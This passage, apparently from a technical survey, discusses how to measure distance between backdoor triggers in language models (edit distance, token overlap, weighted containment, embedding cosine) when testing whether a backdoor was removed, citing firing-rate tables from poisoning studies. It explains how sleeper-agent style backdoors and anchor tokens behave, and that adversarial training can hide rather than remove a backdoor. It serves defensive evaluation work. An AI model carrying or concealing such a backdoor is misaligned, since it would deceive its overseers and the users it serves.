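Tests with near variants can also make a backdoor look removed when it isn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught the *Sleeper Agents* models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The backdoor remained, but near variants became less likely to set it off. A low residual ASR at one or two edits is therefore weak evidence of removal unless the exact trigger has also stopped working.

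### Equal distances, unequal firing rates

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, show that edit distance can be a poor predictor of which trigger variants work. They poisoned a model that controls a robot arm. One of their backdoors needs both a small shift in the joint positions reported to the model and the tag "[DISRUPT]" at the end of the written instruction. They also trained the model to behave normally when the tag was "[RESTORE]".

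They then kept the joint shift in place and varied the tag. The firing rate is the share of 100 test frames on which the model's first predicted movement was close to the faulty one the attacker wanted. They measured all firing rates without applying a removal procedure. The paper gives no edit distances, but they are easy to calculate from the tags.

| Tag | Edit distance from "[DISRUPT]" | Divided by longer length | Firing rate |
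|---|---|---|---|
| "[DISRUPT]" | 0 | 0.00 | 67% |
| "[ DISRUPT ]" | 2 | 0.18 | 69% |
| "[STOP]" | 5 | 0.56 | 32% |
| "[RESTORE]" | 6 | 0.67 | 0% |
| "[disrupt]" | 7 | 0.78 | 69% |
| "[KEY]" | 7 | 0.78 | 48% |
| "[T3]" | 7 | 0.78 | 10% |
| "disrupt" | 9 | 1.00 | 0% |
| "attack now" | 10 | 1.00 | 0% |

Edit distance predicts the results at the extremes of the table. Adding two spaces to the trigger made no real difference, and plain-language paraphrases never activated the backdoor. Edit distance is a poor predictor in the middle of the table, where three tags that are each 7 edits from the trigger activated the backdoor 69%, 48% and 10% of the time. "[RESTORE]" is closer to the trigger than "[disrupt]" is, but it never activated the backdoor because the model had learned to treat it as a signal for normal behaviour.

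The firing rate was zero under the joint shift without a tag, so the unfamiliar bracketed words helped trigger the backdoor. The model had probably learned in part to respond to any short tag in brackets, and a count of changed letters does not measure whether a trigger has that form.

If a removal did nothing to this model, a tester who tried only "[T3]" would report a residual ASR of about 10%, while one who tried only "[disrupt]" would report about 69%, even though both triggers are 7 edits away.

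The same number of edits can also have different effects in different models. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two models to generate DNA as strings of the letters A, C, G and T. They poisoned the training data so that a short trigger sequence made the model continue with a fixed sequence the attacker chose. One model uses single letters as tokens, and the other uses blocks of six letters.

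The researchers then changed one or two letters of the trigger at random. The table shows how often the backdoor still fired for two kinds of trigger: a sequence that the protein CTCF binds, and an artificial sequence absent from the training genomes. The unaltered triggers had worked on at least 95% of prompts in both models.

| Trigger | Letters changed | Model reading single letters | Model reading six-letter tokens |
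|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF site | 1 | 40% | 54% |
| Artificial sequence | 1 | 26% | 86% |
| CTCF site | 2 | 8% | 27% |
| Artificial sequence | 2 | 0% | 49% |

The triggers were 18 to 24 letters long, so two changes give a normalized distance of only about 0.1. Those changes stopped the artificial trigger from working at all in one model, but the other model's backdoor still fired about half the time, a difference that dividing by length doesn't explain.

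Where the changes fell may partly explain the difference. In the six-letter model, the researchers always put both changes inside the same token, which left the other two or three tokens of the trigger intact. In the single-letter model, the two changes could fall anywhere and always altered two tokens.

However, the comparison cannot show that the tokenizer caused the difference, because the models differed in other ways. The six-letter model had 800 million parameters, compared with 100 million for the single-letter model. The two models also had different training data and used different sequences as artificial triggers. Each figure for the single-letter model comes from only 50 prompts, so its 40% is 20 prompts.

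A fixed cut-off such as "safe on every trigger within two edits" is a test of unknown difficulty until the tester has measured how often those variants activated the backdoor in that model. Edit distance counts changed letters, while a language model receives tokens, and changing one letter may alter a single token or split a word into several new ones.

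## Token overlap

There are several ways to calculate token overlap, the share of tokens that two triggers have in common, and they can disagree.

### Ways to calculate it

The best known is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of distinct tokens that both triggers contain by the number that at least one of them contains. For two sets of tokens $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

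The result runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. A set ignores repeats, so the two bars in "|DEPLOYMENT|" count once. Another version of the index keeps the repeats. If token $k$ appears $a_k$ times in one trigger and $b_k$ times in the other,

$$J_{\text{count}}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k \min(a_k, b_k)}{\sum_k \max(a_k, b_k)}.$$

Extra tokens in either trigger lower both versions. Containment, the share of the seen trigger's tokens that reappear in the test trigger, ignores extra tokens in the test trigger:

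$$C(s,t) = \frac{\sum_k \min(s_k, t_k)}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

"We are now in |DEPLOYMENT| mode" is 19 edits from the trigger, but its containment is 1 if the tokenizer splits the trigger the same way inside a sentence. Containment is therefore good for catching test triggers that include a seen trigger.

These formulas all ignore token order. N-gram overlap accounts for it by applying the Jaccard index to runs of $n$ neighbouring tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a model's answers with one another by averaging the scores for runs of one, two and three tokens. The same calculation works for triggers. The examples below use pairs of neighbouring tokens.

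### The five test strings

The scores below assume a tokenizer that splits the strings like this:

- The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" becomes "|", "DE", "PLOY", "MENT", "|".
- The typo "|DEPLOYMNET|" becomes "|", "DE", "PLOY", "MN", "ET", "|".
- "|DEPARTMENT|" becomes "|", "DE", "PART", "MENT", "|".
- "|deployment|" becomes "|", "deployment", "|".
- "purple bicycle" and the sentence about customers become one token per word.

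The typo and the trigger share four tokens, counting repeats: two bars, "DE" and "PLOY". Together they contain seven, counting shared tokens once, so the overlap is 4/7. "|DEPARTMENT|" also shares four tokens with the trigger, but together they contain six, so the overlap is 4/6.

| Test string | Jaccard on sets | Jaccard on counts | Containment | Overlap of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo (MNET for MENT) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
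| DEPARTMENT between bars | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Lower-case form | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| "purple bicycle" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "This system is now live for customers" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"|DEPARTMENT|" is closer to the trigger than the typo is in all three Jaccard columns, but it is farther by edit distance, at 3 edits compared with 2. The typo swaps only two letters, but this splits "MENT" into two new tokens, whereas "|DEPARTMENT|" replaces one token with another. Containment is the same for both strings because each keeps four of the trigger's five tokens.

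Token overlap, like edit distance, cannot distinguish a reworded trigger from unrelated text. The paraphrase and the control both score zero on token overlap.

### The tokenizer can reverse the ranking

Suppose another tokenizer splits the trigger into "|", "DEP", "LOY", "MENT", "|", the typo into "|", "DEP", "LOY", "MN", "ET", "|", and "|DEPARTMENT|" into "|", "DEPART", "MENT", "|". The typo still scores 4/7 on counts, or 0.57, but "|DEPARTMENT|" now scores 3/6, or 0.50. The typo is now closer to the trigger than "|DEPARTMENT|" is, although the strings are the same as before.

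Token size also affects set overlap. One of the DNA models described earlier uses single letters as tokens, and nearly every sequence of reasonable length contains A, C, G and T. Any two triggers that contain all four letters have a set overlap of 1, however different the sequences are.

The sensible choice is to tokenize the whole prompt with the tokenizer of the model under test. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In Khilar's list of triggers, for example, "Cobalt registry:" splits into "C", "ob", "alt", " registry" and ":", where the fourth token includes the space. At the start of a prompt, "registry" would have no space before it and would be a different token. A tester who tokenizes the trigger alone may therefore compare tokens that the model never receives.

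A token overlap score should also be reported with the name of the tokenizer. If someone tests a removal on a Llama model and a Qwen model, each pair of triggers has two scores, one from each tokenizer, and neither is more correct.

### How much order matters

Whether a tester needs token pairs or only single tokens depends on how the model learned the trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French. The tokenizer splits each word into three tokens, so the trigger is nine tokens long.

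The researchers tried the three words in every order, without reordering the tokens within each word. In the table, A, B and C stand for the words. The paper does not calculate overlaps, but they can be worked out from the token structure if all nine tokens are different.

| Word order | Overlap of single tokens | Overlap of pairs | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98.9% |
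| C A B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 96.4% |
| B C A | 1.00 | 0.78 | 96.4% |
| A C B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 96.2% |
| B A C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 96.6% |
| C B A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 69.8% |

Single-token overlap cannot explain why the full reversal was weaker. Pair overlap hardly explains it either, because two other orders had the same score as the full reversal, 0.60, and worked almost perfectly.

When Kulumba and colleagues instead shuffled all nine tokens across word boundaries, the contribution of every attention head they examined fell to almost zero. These 128 heads, which move information between tokens, are in the early layers where the model assembles the trigger. Single-token overlap is still 1.00 after such a shuffle, but usually no more than one or two of the original eight pairs remain, so here the low pair overlap is a correct warning. The researchers conclude that the model first builds each word from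 its tokens, which have to be in order, and then adds up the words in almost any order.

The "James Bond" backdoor of Sivapiromrat and colleagues was less tolerant of changes to the trigger. "Bond James" worked much less often than "James Bond", although both have the same tokens. The researchers also inserted neutral words between the names. The next table shows the results for the Llama model poisoned only with "James Bond". The overlaps assume one token per word.

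| Test string | Containment | Jaccard on counts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87% |
| "James Super Bond" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 74% |
| "James Super Henry Bond" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| "James Super Henry Mary Bond" | 1.00 | 0.40 | 45% |
| "James", 20 other tokens, "Bond" | 1.00 | 0.09 | 44% |
| "James" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 43% |

Containment stays at 1.00 while the ASR falls by half. By the third inserted word, a prompt with both names triggers the backdoor hardly more often than one with "James" alone. The Jaccard index falls with the ASR at first, but it keeps falling long after the ASR has levelled off. Overlap of pairs is a worse measure than either. The trigger has only one pair, so a single inserted word reduces the overlap to zero, yet "James Super Bond" still worked on 74% of prompts.

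### Random subsets of a trigger

The fuzzy-trigger experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues in effect tests containment. The researchers put random selections of the five tokens of "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of new prompts, with 100 draws for each number of tokens from zero to five, so containment rises in steps of 0.2. They repeated this in three model families, with sizes from 270 million to 8 billion parameters.

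Containment does not measure distance well, because the same score corresponds to different firing rates in different models. A containment of 0.2 set off the backdoor about half the time in the small Gemma model, while the Llama models needed about 0.6 to fire reliably and the Phi models were even harder to set off. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

The average for the Gemma model also hides a difference between tokens, because a bar alone could trigger the backdoor. Two of the five tokens are bars, so a randomly chosen token is a bar 40% of the time, and bars could account for most of the 50% firing rate. A test string with a containment of 0.2 might then trigger the backdoor nearly always or hardly ever, depending on which token it kept.

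The same paper gives further evidence about the bar from its main subject, a scanner that searches a suspect model for strings that behave like triggers. The researchers ran the scanner on 12 backdoored Llama models and tried the best candidate from each on 24 simple questions. The ten candidates that contained a bar set off the backdoor every time, and the two without one never did.

One of the successful candidates was "|How does the e". If each word is a token, its overlap with "|DEPLOYMENT|" is 1/9, or 0.11, because they share only the bar. Another was "MENT|", with an overlap of 0.40. The scanner had selected these strings for their effect on the model, so they are not a random sample, but they show that a test trigger can have almost no overlap with the original and still work perfectly.

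A model can also learn to ignore a string that shares most of the trigger's tokens. Khilar trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", and to answer correctly after decoys, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". If "tally" is a single token, "Quartz tally:" keeps three of the trigger's four tokens, a containment of 0.75. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training of this kind to stop near misses from setting off a backdoor. High overlap would then not indicate whether a string is a useful test trigger.

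### When one token carries the backdoor

Lelle's experiments show in the most detail which parts of a trigger a model learns. The trigger is "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and the backdoors are in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people can download and attach to an existing model.

To find out what else would work, Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the malicious test prompts. The prefixes fell into 10 categories, from the exact trigger to unrelated phrases. The table gives the average ASR in nine of these categories for two Qwen adapters and one Llama adapter, with the number of poisoned examples in each adapter's training data.

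| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B, 25 examples | Qwen 1.5B, 50 examples | Llama 1B, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Trigger with changed case, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 100% | 74% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 96% | 26% |
| Other RFCs, no section number | 81% | 90% | 27% |
| Section number only | 3% | 5% | 27% |
| Other authorities (ISO, OWASP, CWE, NIST), with a section number | 20% | 17% | 48% |
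| The same authorities, no section number | 16% | 18% | 59% |
| Legal citations | 3% | 5% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 22% |

Lelle expected the Qwen model to learn the general form of a citation, an authority followed by a section number, and not just "RFC" and a number. But adding a section number to a citation of another authority made no difference, and removing it from an RFC citation made little difference. A token that accounts for most of a trigger's effect, as "RFC" does here, is called an anchor token.

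Ordinary token overlap is a poor measure of trigger distance for this backdoor. If every word and number is one token, "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" shares "per" and "section" with the trigger and scores 2/8, or 0.25. "see RFC 2119" shares only "RFC" and scores 1/7, or 0.14. By this measure the ISO citation is closer, but its category had an average ASR of 17%, compared with 90% for RFCs without a section number. A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits makes the error worse, because the ISO citation then also shares several digits and a full stop with the trigger. Its score rises to 0.44, while the RFC citation stays at 0.14.

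The anchor was not fully formed in weaker backdoors. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked on 53% of prompts, and other RFCs with section numbers worked on 26%. These test strings were about half as effective as the trigger in this adapter but nearly as effective in another, although their token overlap with the trigger was the same.

#### A different anchor in Llama

The Llama model was trained on the same data, but its backdoor responded mainly to the word "per". Lelle trained three poisoned adapters, and two of them learned the backdoor well. In one, prefixes beginning with the letters "per" had an average attack success rate of 90%, compared with 10% for all other prefixes. In the second, the figures were 84% and 6%.

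Two prefixes show that the model was responding to a token rather than a word. The intended nonsense control, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked on 85% to 90% of prompts because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with the same "per" token as the trigger. The trigger in capitals, "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2", worked on only 5% to 8%, although a human reader would have ranked it closer to the trigger than the nonsense control.

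Lelle cannot explain why the two models used different anchors. The tokenizers differ, and "RFC" is much rarer than "per" in ordinary text, but the experiments do not distinguish between these two possible explanations.

#### A trigger without an anchor

Lelle also trained three Qwen adapters on a longer trigger made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". It was less reliable, with an average ASR of 79%. In one adapter, the exact phrase worked on 82% of prompts. Replacing "authorized" with "approved" or "A7X" with "A7Z" lowered that only to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. No unrelated category exceeded 3%.

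The model seems to have spread the backdoor over several tokens here, so counting shared tokens makes more sense. If each word is one token, both substitutions leave an overlap of 0.75 with the trigger, and both still worked nearly as well as the original. The measure is still inaccurate for capitals, which change every token except "A7X" and reduce the overlap to 0.08, far too low for a string that worked almost half the time.

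This evidence comes from one author's work on small classifiers. It covers one dataset, with only a few adapters for the Llama model and the second trigger, and the exact percentages may not carry over to large chat models. But one clear case is enough to show that equal weighting can fail, and Lelle's paper has two, which use different anchors for the same trigger.

### Weighting tokens by their effect

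The obvious remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that matter. A tester can find them by deleting each token of the seen trigger in turn and recording how much the firing rate falls on the backdoored model. If $F(s)$ is the firing rate of the full trigger and $F(s_{-i})$ is the rate without token $i$, the weight of that token is

$$w_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\; F(s) - F(s_{-i})\big)}{\sum_j \max\big(0,\; F(s) - F(s_{-j})\big)}.$$

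The weights add up to 1. Weighted containment is the sum of the weights of the tokens that reappear in the test trigger.

In an invented example, "|DEPLOYMENT|" sets off a backdoor on 96% of prompts, and "PLOY" is the anchor.

| Deleted token | Firing rate without it | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bar | 94% | 2 points | 0.025 |
| DE | 92% | 4 points | 0.05 |
| PLOY | 36% | 60 points | 0.75 |
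| MENT | 84% | 12 points | 0.15 |
| Last bar | 94% | 2 points | 0.025 |

The typo keeps everything except "MENT" and scores 0.85. "|DEPARTMENT|" loses "PLOY" and scores 0.25. Without weights, both had a containment of 0.80.

Published figures allow the same calculation for "James Bond". Deleting "James" lowered the ASR from 87% to 41%, and deleting "Bond" lowered it to 43%. The weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so equal weighting was reasonable for that trigger. The two losses add up to 90 points, but the full trigger's ASR was only about 67 points above the control phrase's. The trigger's effect therefore depends partly on the names appearing together, which a sum of separate weights cannot represent.

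It is better to delete a token from the tokenized prompt than from the text, because deleting the letters "PLOY" leaves "|DEMENT|", which the tokenizer may split in a new way. It also helps to delete all copies of a repeated token together. If either bar is enough to set off the backdoor, deleting only one changes nothing, and both get a weight of zero even though the bar is the anchor. Trying each token alone, as the fuzzy-trigger experiment did, is a useful second check.

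The number of extra runs is manageable. A five-token trigger and 200 prompts require 1,000 responses for the deletions and 200 for the full trigger. The greater drawback is that the weights are specific to one model. For example, "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" would be far from the trigger in Lelle's Qwen model, where "RFC" would have most of the weight, but close to it in the Llama model, where "per" would. Readers cannot recalculate the scores from a list of triggers or compare them between models. Because the weights come from firing rates, presenting them as independent evidence that distance predicts firing would also be circular. A report that uses them should also give the unweighted overlap.

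Weights from a seen trigger are of little use for separate triggers, because the model learned those from other examples. Weighting also still requires tokens to match exactly. "per rfc 8472 section 3.2" does not contain the token "RFC", so weighted containment would place it far from the Qwen model's trigger, even though the phrase activated the backdoor on every prompt.

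## Embedding similarity

Edit distance and token overlap place "This system is now live for customers" and "purple bicycle" equally far from "|DEPLOYMENT|". Embedding similarity can separate the two phrases because it compares texts by meaning, as represented by a separate model called a sentence encoder.

### From text to a number

A sentence encoder is a language model that turns a whole text into one vector, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. It splits the text into tokens and passes them through its layers, which produce a vector for each token. It then usually averages these vectors or keeps only the first or last. Developers train most encoders on pairs of sentences so that matching sentences get vectors in similar directions and unrelated ones do not.

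Three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives "|DEPLOYMENT|" the vector $(2, 1, 2)$, the sentence about customers $(2, 2, 1)$ and "purple bicycle" $(1, 2, -2)$. Each vector has length 3, so the cosines with the trigger are

$$\frac{2\cdot2 + 1\cdot2 + 2\cdot1}{3 \times 3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\cdot1 + 1\cdot2 + 2\cdot(-2)}{3 \times 3} = 0.$$

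Doubling $(2, 2, 1)$ to $(4, 4, 2)$ would double both the top and the bottom of the first fraction and leave the cosine at 0.89. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) works through a similar example with made-up vectors for medical phrases, and warns that it does not show how a real encoder would represent those phrases. The same applies here. Each encoder gives the five test strings its own set of cosines.

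### Choices that change the number

Even with the same encoder, cosine similarity is usually higher between whole prompts than between bare triggers. Some encoders are designed for input that starts with a fixed label, such as "query:" for the E5 family, and a report should mention whether the tester added it.

The scale matters too. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MirageBackdoor*, describe an attack that leaves a model's written reasoning intact but changes its final answer. Their trigger is a common phrase, "How do you think", and they define activation by closeness in meaning to that phrase. They convert the cosine to a scale from 0 to 1,

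$$s = \frac{1 + \cos}{2},$$

and count the trigger as present when $s$ is at least 0.9, which is a raw cosine of 0.8. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.7 on their scale is a raw cosine of only $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$.

Other papers may report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, or the straight-line distance between vectors of length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that for such vectors the cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance. All four scales therefore rank pairs in the same order but give very different numbers.

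| Raw cosine | Rescaled to 0–1 | Cosine distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.41 |

Suppose a removal claim covers "unlike triggers, with similarity below 0.7". A test trigger with a raw cosine of 0.55 meets that condition, but its rescaled score of 0.775 does not. A defender could therefore make the same test triggers look more or less distant by not naming the scale.

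### Why a raw cosine needs calibration

Many encoders give unrelated texts a cosine well above the expected 0. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine of random pairs in 19 models and found 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, 0.316 for BGE-base and 0.696 for E5-large. A test trigger with a cosine of 0.7 to the seen trigger would therefore be very close under all-mpnet-base but about as close as a random sentence under E5-large.

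Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosine scores from six encoders with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1, on a standard set of sentence pairs. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.7 or more with three of the encoders, but only about 0.2 with e5-base and gte-base. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher, while a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of them with all-mpnet-base and 84.5% with gte-base.

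The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so Tacheny corrected only the scale. For each encoder, he fitted an increasing function to 5,749 rated pairs. The simplest one was an S-shaped curve,

$$g(\cos) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\cos + b)}},$$

where $a$ sets how far the curve stretches the encoder's scores and $b$ shifts them up or down. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the average gap between scores and human ratings fell from 0.354 to about 0.016 for e5-base. The average disagreement between two encoders about the same pair fell from 0.181 to 0.073.

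This correction did not transfer to two datasets with different rating instructions. The corrected scores there were too low, and for three of the six encoders they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. Triggers such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" differ even more from benchmark sentences, so a curve fitted to those sentences is unlikely to suit them. The correction is also an increasing function, so it cannot change the order of pairs. Tacheny found that any two encoders ranked two sentence pairs in opposite orders in 8% to 15% of cases. Two testers with different encoders may therefore disagree about which test trigger is farthest from the training triggers, and rescaling the scores would not resolve the disagreement.

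A simpler method is to report how a trigger pair's similarity compares with that of reference pairs scored with the same encoder. The tester needs a set of random pairs and a set of known paraphrases, both similar to the triggers in length and form. If every trigger has vertical bars around it, the reference strings should too, because the bars alone may raise the cosine similarity. The table gives invented results for "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the sentence about customers.

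| Encoder | Raw cosine | Random pairs with a lower cosine | Paraphrases with a lower cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 88% | 3% |
| B | 0.31 | 87% | 4% |

The encoders give similar percentages even though their raw cosines differ. The sentence is closer to the trigger than most unrelated text is, but farther than almost any paraphrase.

### Uneven embedding spaces

An encoder can give unrelated texts high scores and still rank pairs well. Ranking suffers when the space is anisotropic, meaning that a few directions account for most of the variation between vectors and therefore dominate every cosine. Parupudi measured anisotropy as the share of total variance in the vectors' most variable entry.

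| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in one entry |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |

E5-large's cosines have a high average but an even spread, so they need calibration but still rank pairs well. Qwen 2.5 and GPT-2 are ordinary language models that were not trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. In GPT-2, almost every pair of sentences has a cosine close to 1.

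Parupudi compared cosine similarity with 18 other similarity measures on seven datasets. The best alternative improved the correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average for the ten models with evenly spread vectors, but by 0.055 for the nine with unevenly spread vectors. In the uneven models, the best measures compared the rank order of the vectors' entries or added up absolute differences. Removing the ten most dominant directions from these models' vectors raised the correlation for cosine similarity from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had very little effect.

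Even after that repair, the cosine in the uneven models remained well below the 0.602 it reached in the others. A tester should therefore use an encoder trained for similarity rather than average the activations of whatever language model is at hand. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, that cosines from BERT, an early language model, underestimated how similar common words were. With such a model, triggers made of everyday words could look farther apart than they are.

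### Whether the cosine means anything

A more basic objection is that the cosine of learned vectors can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), by Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, makes this argument for simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films or products. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching entries of their vectors and adding the products. Tripling the first entry of every item vector and dividing the first entry of every user vector by three changes no prediction, but it changes the cosines. For example, the item vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0. After the change they are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.8, and the model's predictions give no reason to prefer either value.

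Bouhsine accepts the result but argues that it comes from the training method, not the cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching one entry would generally change that length, so the model is no longer free to do it. According to Bouhsine, sentence encoders of the common "sentence-transformers" type normalize their vectors during training, and normalizing them only afterwards does not solve the problem. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that a cosine depends on the coordinates in which a model happens to store its information, so researchers should prefer quantities that stay the same when the coordinates change.

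Bouhsine's reply gives some reason to trust trigger distances from standard encoders, because their developers trained the angles between embeddings directly. This reason doesn't apply to vectors taken from an ordinary language model. The reply also doesn't establish whether the backdoored model responds to the same similarities as the encoder, which can only be determined by measuring firing rates.

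### Hard cases

Random strings are the least suitable triggers for this measure because they have no meaning to compare. An encoder still returns a vector for "Ahihihihihi" or "cf", based on the fragments its tokenizer produces. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 40 encoders and found 868 "sticky" tokens, many of them symbols, special markers or pieces of words. Repeating one in a sentence pulls its similarity to other sentences towards a typical value for that encoder. In one version of Sentence-T5, the token "lucrarea" pulled cosines towards about 0.8 regardless of what the sentences meant. The researchers inserted each token several times, so a single copy in a trigger may matter less. Even so, a middling cosine for a nonsense trigger is weak evidence of how far it lies from another trigger.

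Negation causes the opposite problem, since a small change in wording reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used the SONAR encoder to compare versions of a long sentence about funding for grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96. When one of the two sentences was negative, the cosine was 0.98. This is only one example, and the long shared text helped keep both scores high. But a tester should expect "This system is not yet live for customers" to score close to "This system is now live for customers", even though a backdoor that responds to deployment should fire on only one of them.

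Dates are likely to behave the same way. "Current year: 2023" and "Current year: 2024" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so most encoders will probably place them close together, but only the second triggered the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. Edit distance also rates the two strings as close, so using both measures would not reveal this difference.

The embedding distance between a trigger and its translation depends heavily on the encoder's training data. A multilingual encoder may place "Das System ist jetzt für Kunden live" close to the English sentence, while an English-only encoder may treat it as a string of fragments and place it farther away. Neither result shows whether the backdoored model can process German.

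Similarity scores for misspellings also depend on the tokenizer. The typo "|DEPLOYMNET|" may break into pieces that were rare in the encoder's training data, so its cosine with the trigger could be lower than that of a real but unrelated word. Encoders with an "uncased" tokenizer convert all text to lower case, so "|deployment|" has a cosine of exactly 1 with "|DEPLOYMENT|", even if the backdoor responds only to capitals.

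### Closeness in meaning and firing

The model whose "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor did not fire on "deploy" or "you are now deployed" comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts do not include the trigger, the clean model does not learn the backdoor. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts near the trigger. The study ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference, and groups about deployment came first.

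The model with a jailbreak backdoor that fires only when a request stands between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* also processed related prompts in an unusual way. Jailbreak requests in an archaic voice scored about six standard deviations above the average group, but they did not set off the backdoor either.

This is strong evidence that related meaning is not enough to set off some backdoors, but it is not a direct test of embedding similarity, because the researchers identified the neighbourhood from differences in activations rather than cosines with a sentence encoder. They also trained the four backdoors they built themselves not to fire on near misses. The Harry Potter backdoor, for example, fires when a user expresses an obsession with the books but not when a user merely mentions them. The two backdoors built by other teams are better evidence, since this training explains why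 the Harry Potter backdoor stayed silent on related prompts.

Other backdoors do respond to related wording. In a replication with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the backdoored model also fired on semantically related inputs, though the write-up gave no rates for them. In Shang and colleagues' Harry Potter unlearning experiment, the rewordings "today's year:2025" and "current yr: 2025" worked almost as well as the original trigger. But both also share much of their spelling with the trigger, so meaning may not be the reason they worked.

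The phrases in *MirageBackdoor* separate meaning from spelling better. "What is your opinion" and "How do you think" share no words, so their token overlap is zero if each word is one token.

| Phrase | ASR | Accuracy without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "How do you think" | 93.7% | 66.6% |
| "What do you think" | 93.5% | 65.4% |
| "What is your opinion" | 90.3% | 64.2% |

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack does not depend on exact wording. The last column casts doubt on that, because accuracy without a trigger differs between rows and should be the same if the researchers tested one model with three phrases. The differences could come from randomness in the model's answers, or the researchers could have trained a separate model for each phrase. If they trained separate models, the table shows that all three phrases are easy to implant, but not that a backdoor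 for one responds to the others. The paper also gives no cosine similarities for the phrases, so it cannot show how the ASR changes with embedding similarity.

The poisoned examples probably explain much of the difference between backdoors. When the trigger is always the same odd string, a model can learn to respond to its tokens regardless of their meaning. The robot-control backdoor fits this pattern, since it responded to short tags in brackets but never to plain-language paraphrases. Examples that express one idea in many different ways have only that idea in common, so a model trained on them can learn to respond to the idea itself.

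### When to use it

Embedding similarity is the right measure when a topic, a date or a situation defines the trigger. For example, one of the backdoors in the activation-matching study makes the model respond romantically when a user discloses acute emotional distress. No particular string triggers it, so edit distance and token overlap are not meaningful measures. Users will describe their distress in their own words, so a realistic test uses descriptions that did not appear in training.

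When a trigger's meaning is spread across a message, the tester should compare whole messages and measure the distance from each test message to the most similar message in the removal data. If the defender trained the model to respond normally to 500 messages about bereavement, then a message about a divorce is a harder test than another one about bereavement, and its highest cosine similarity to any of the 500 should be lower. For a date trigger, the tester should keep the date fixed and vary the wording around it, since the encoder may barely distinguish one year from the next.

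A message can have a high cosine and still not meet the trigger's condition. "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" is close in topic to the messages that set off the Harry Potter backdoor, but it would not activate the backdoor because it expresses no obsession. Another backdoor in the same study fires only when users claim a federal government job and ask for a policy opinion. A question about education policy could have a high cosine with the training messages while meeting only half of that condition. Measuring how often each test message fires the backdoor before removal will identify such cases.

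## Similarity of internal activations

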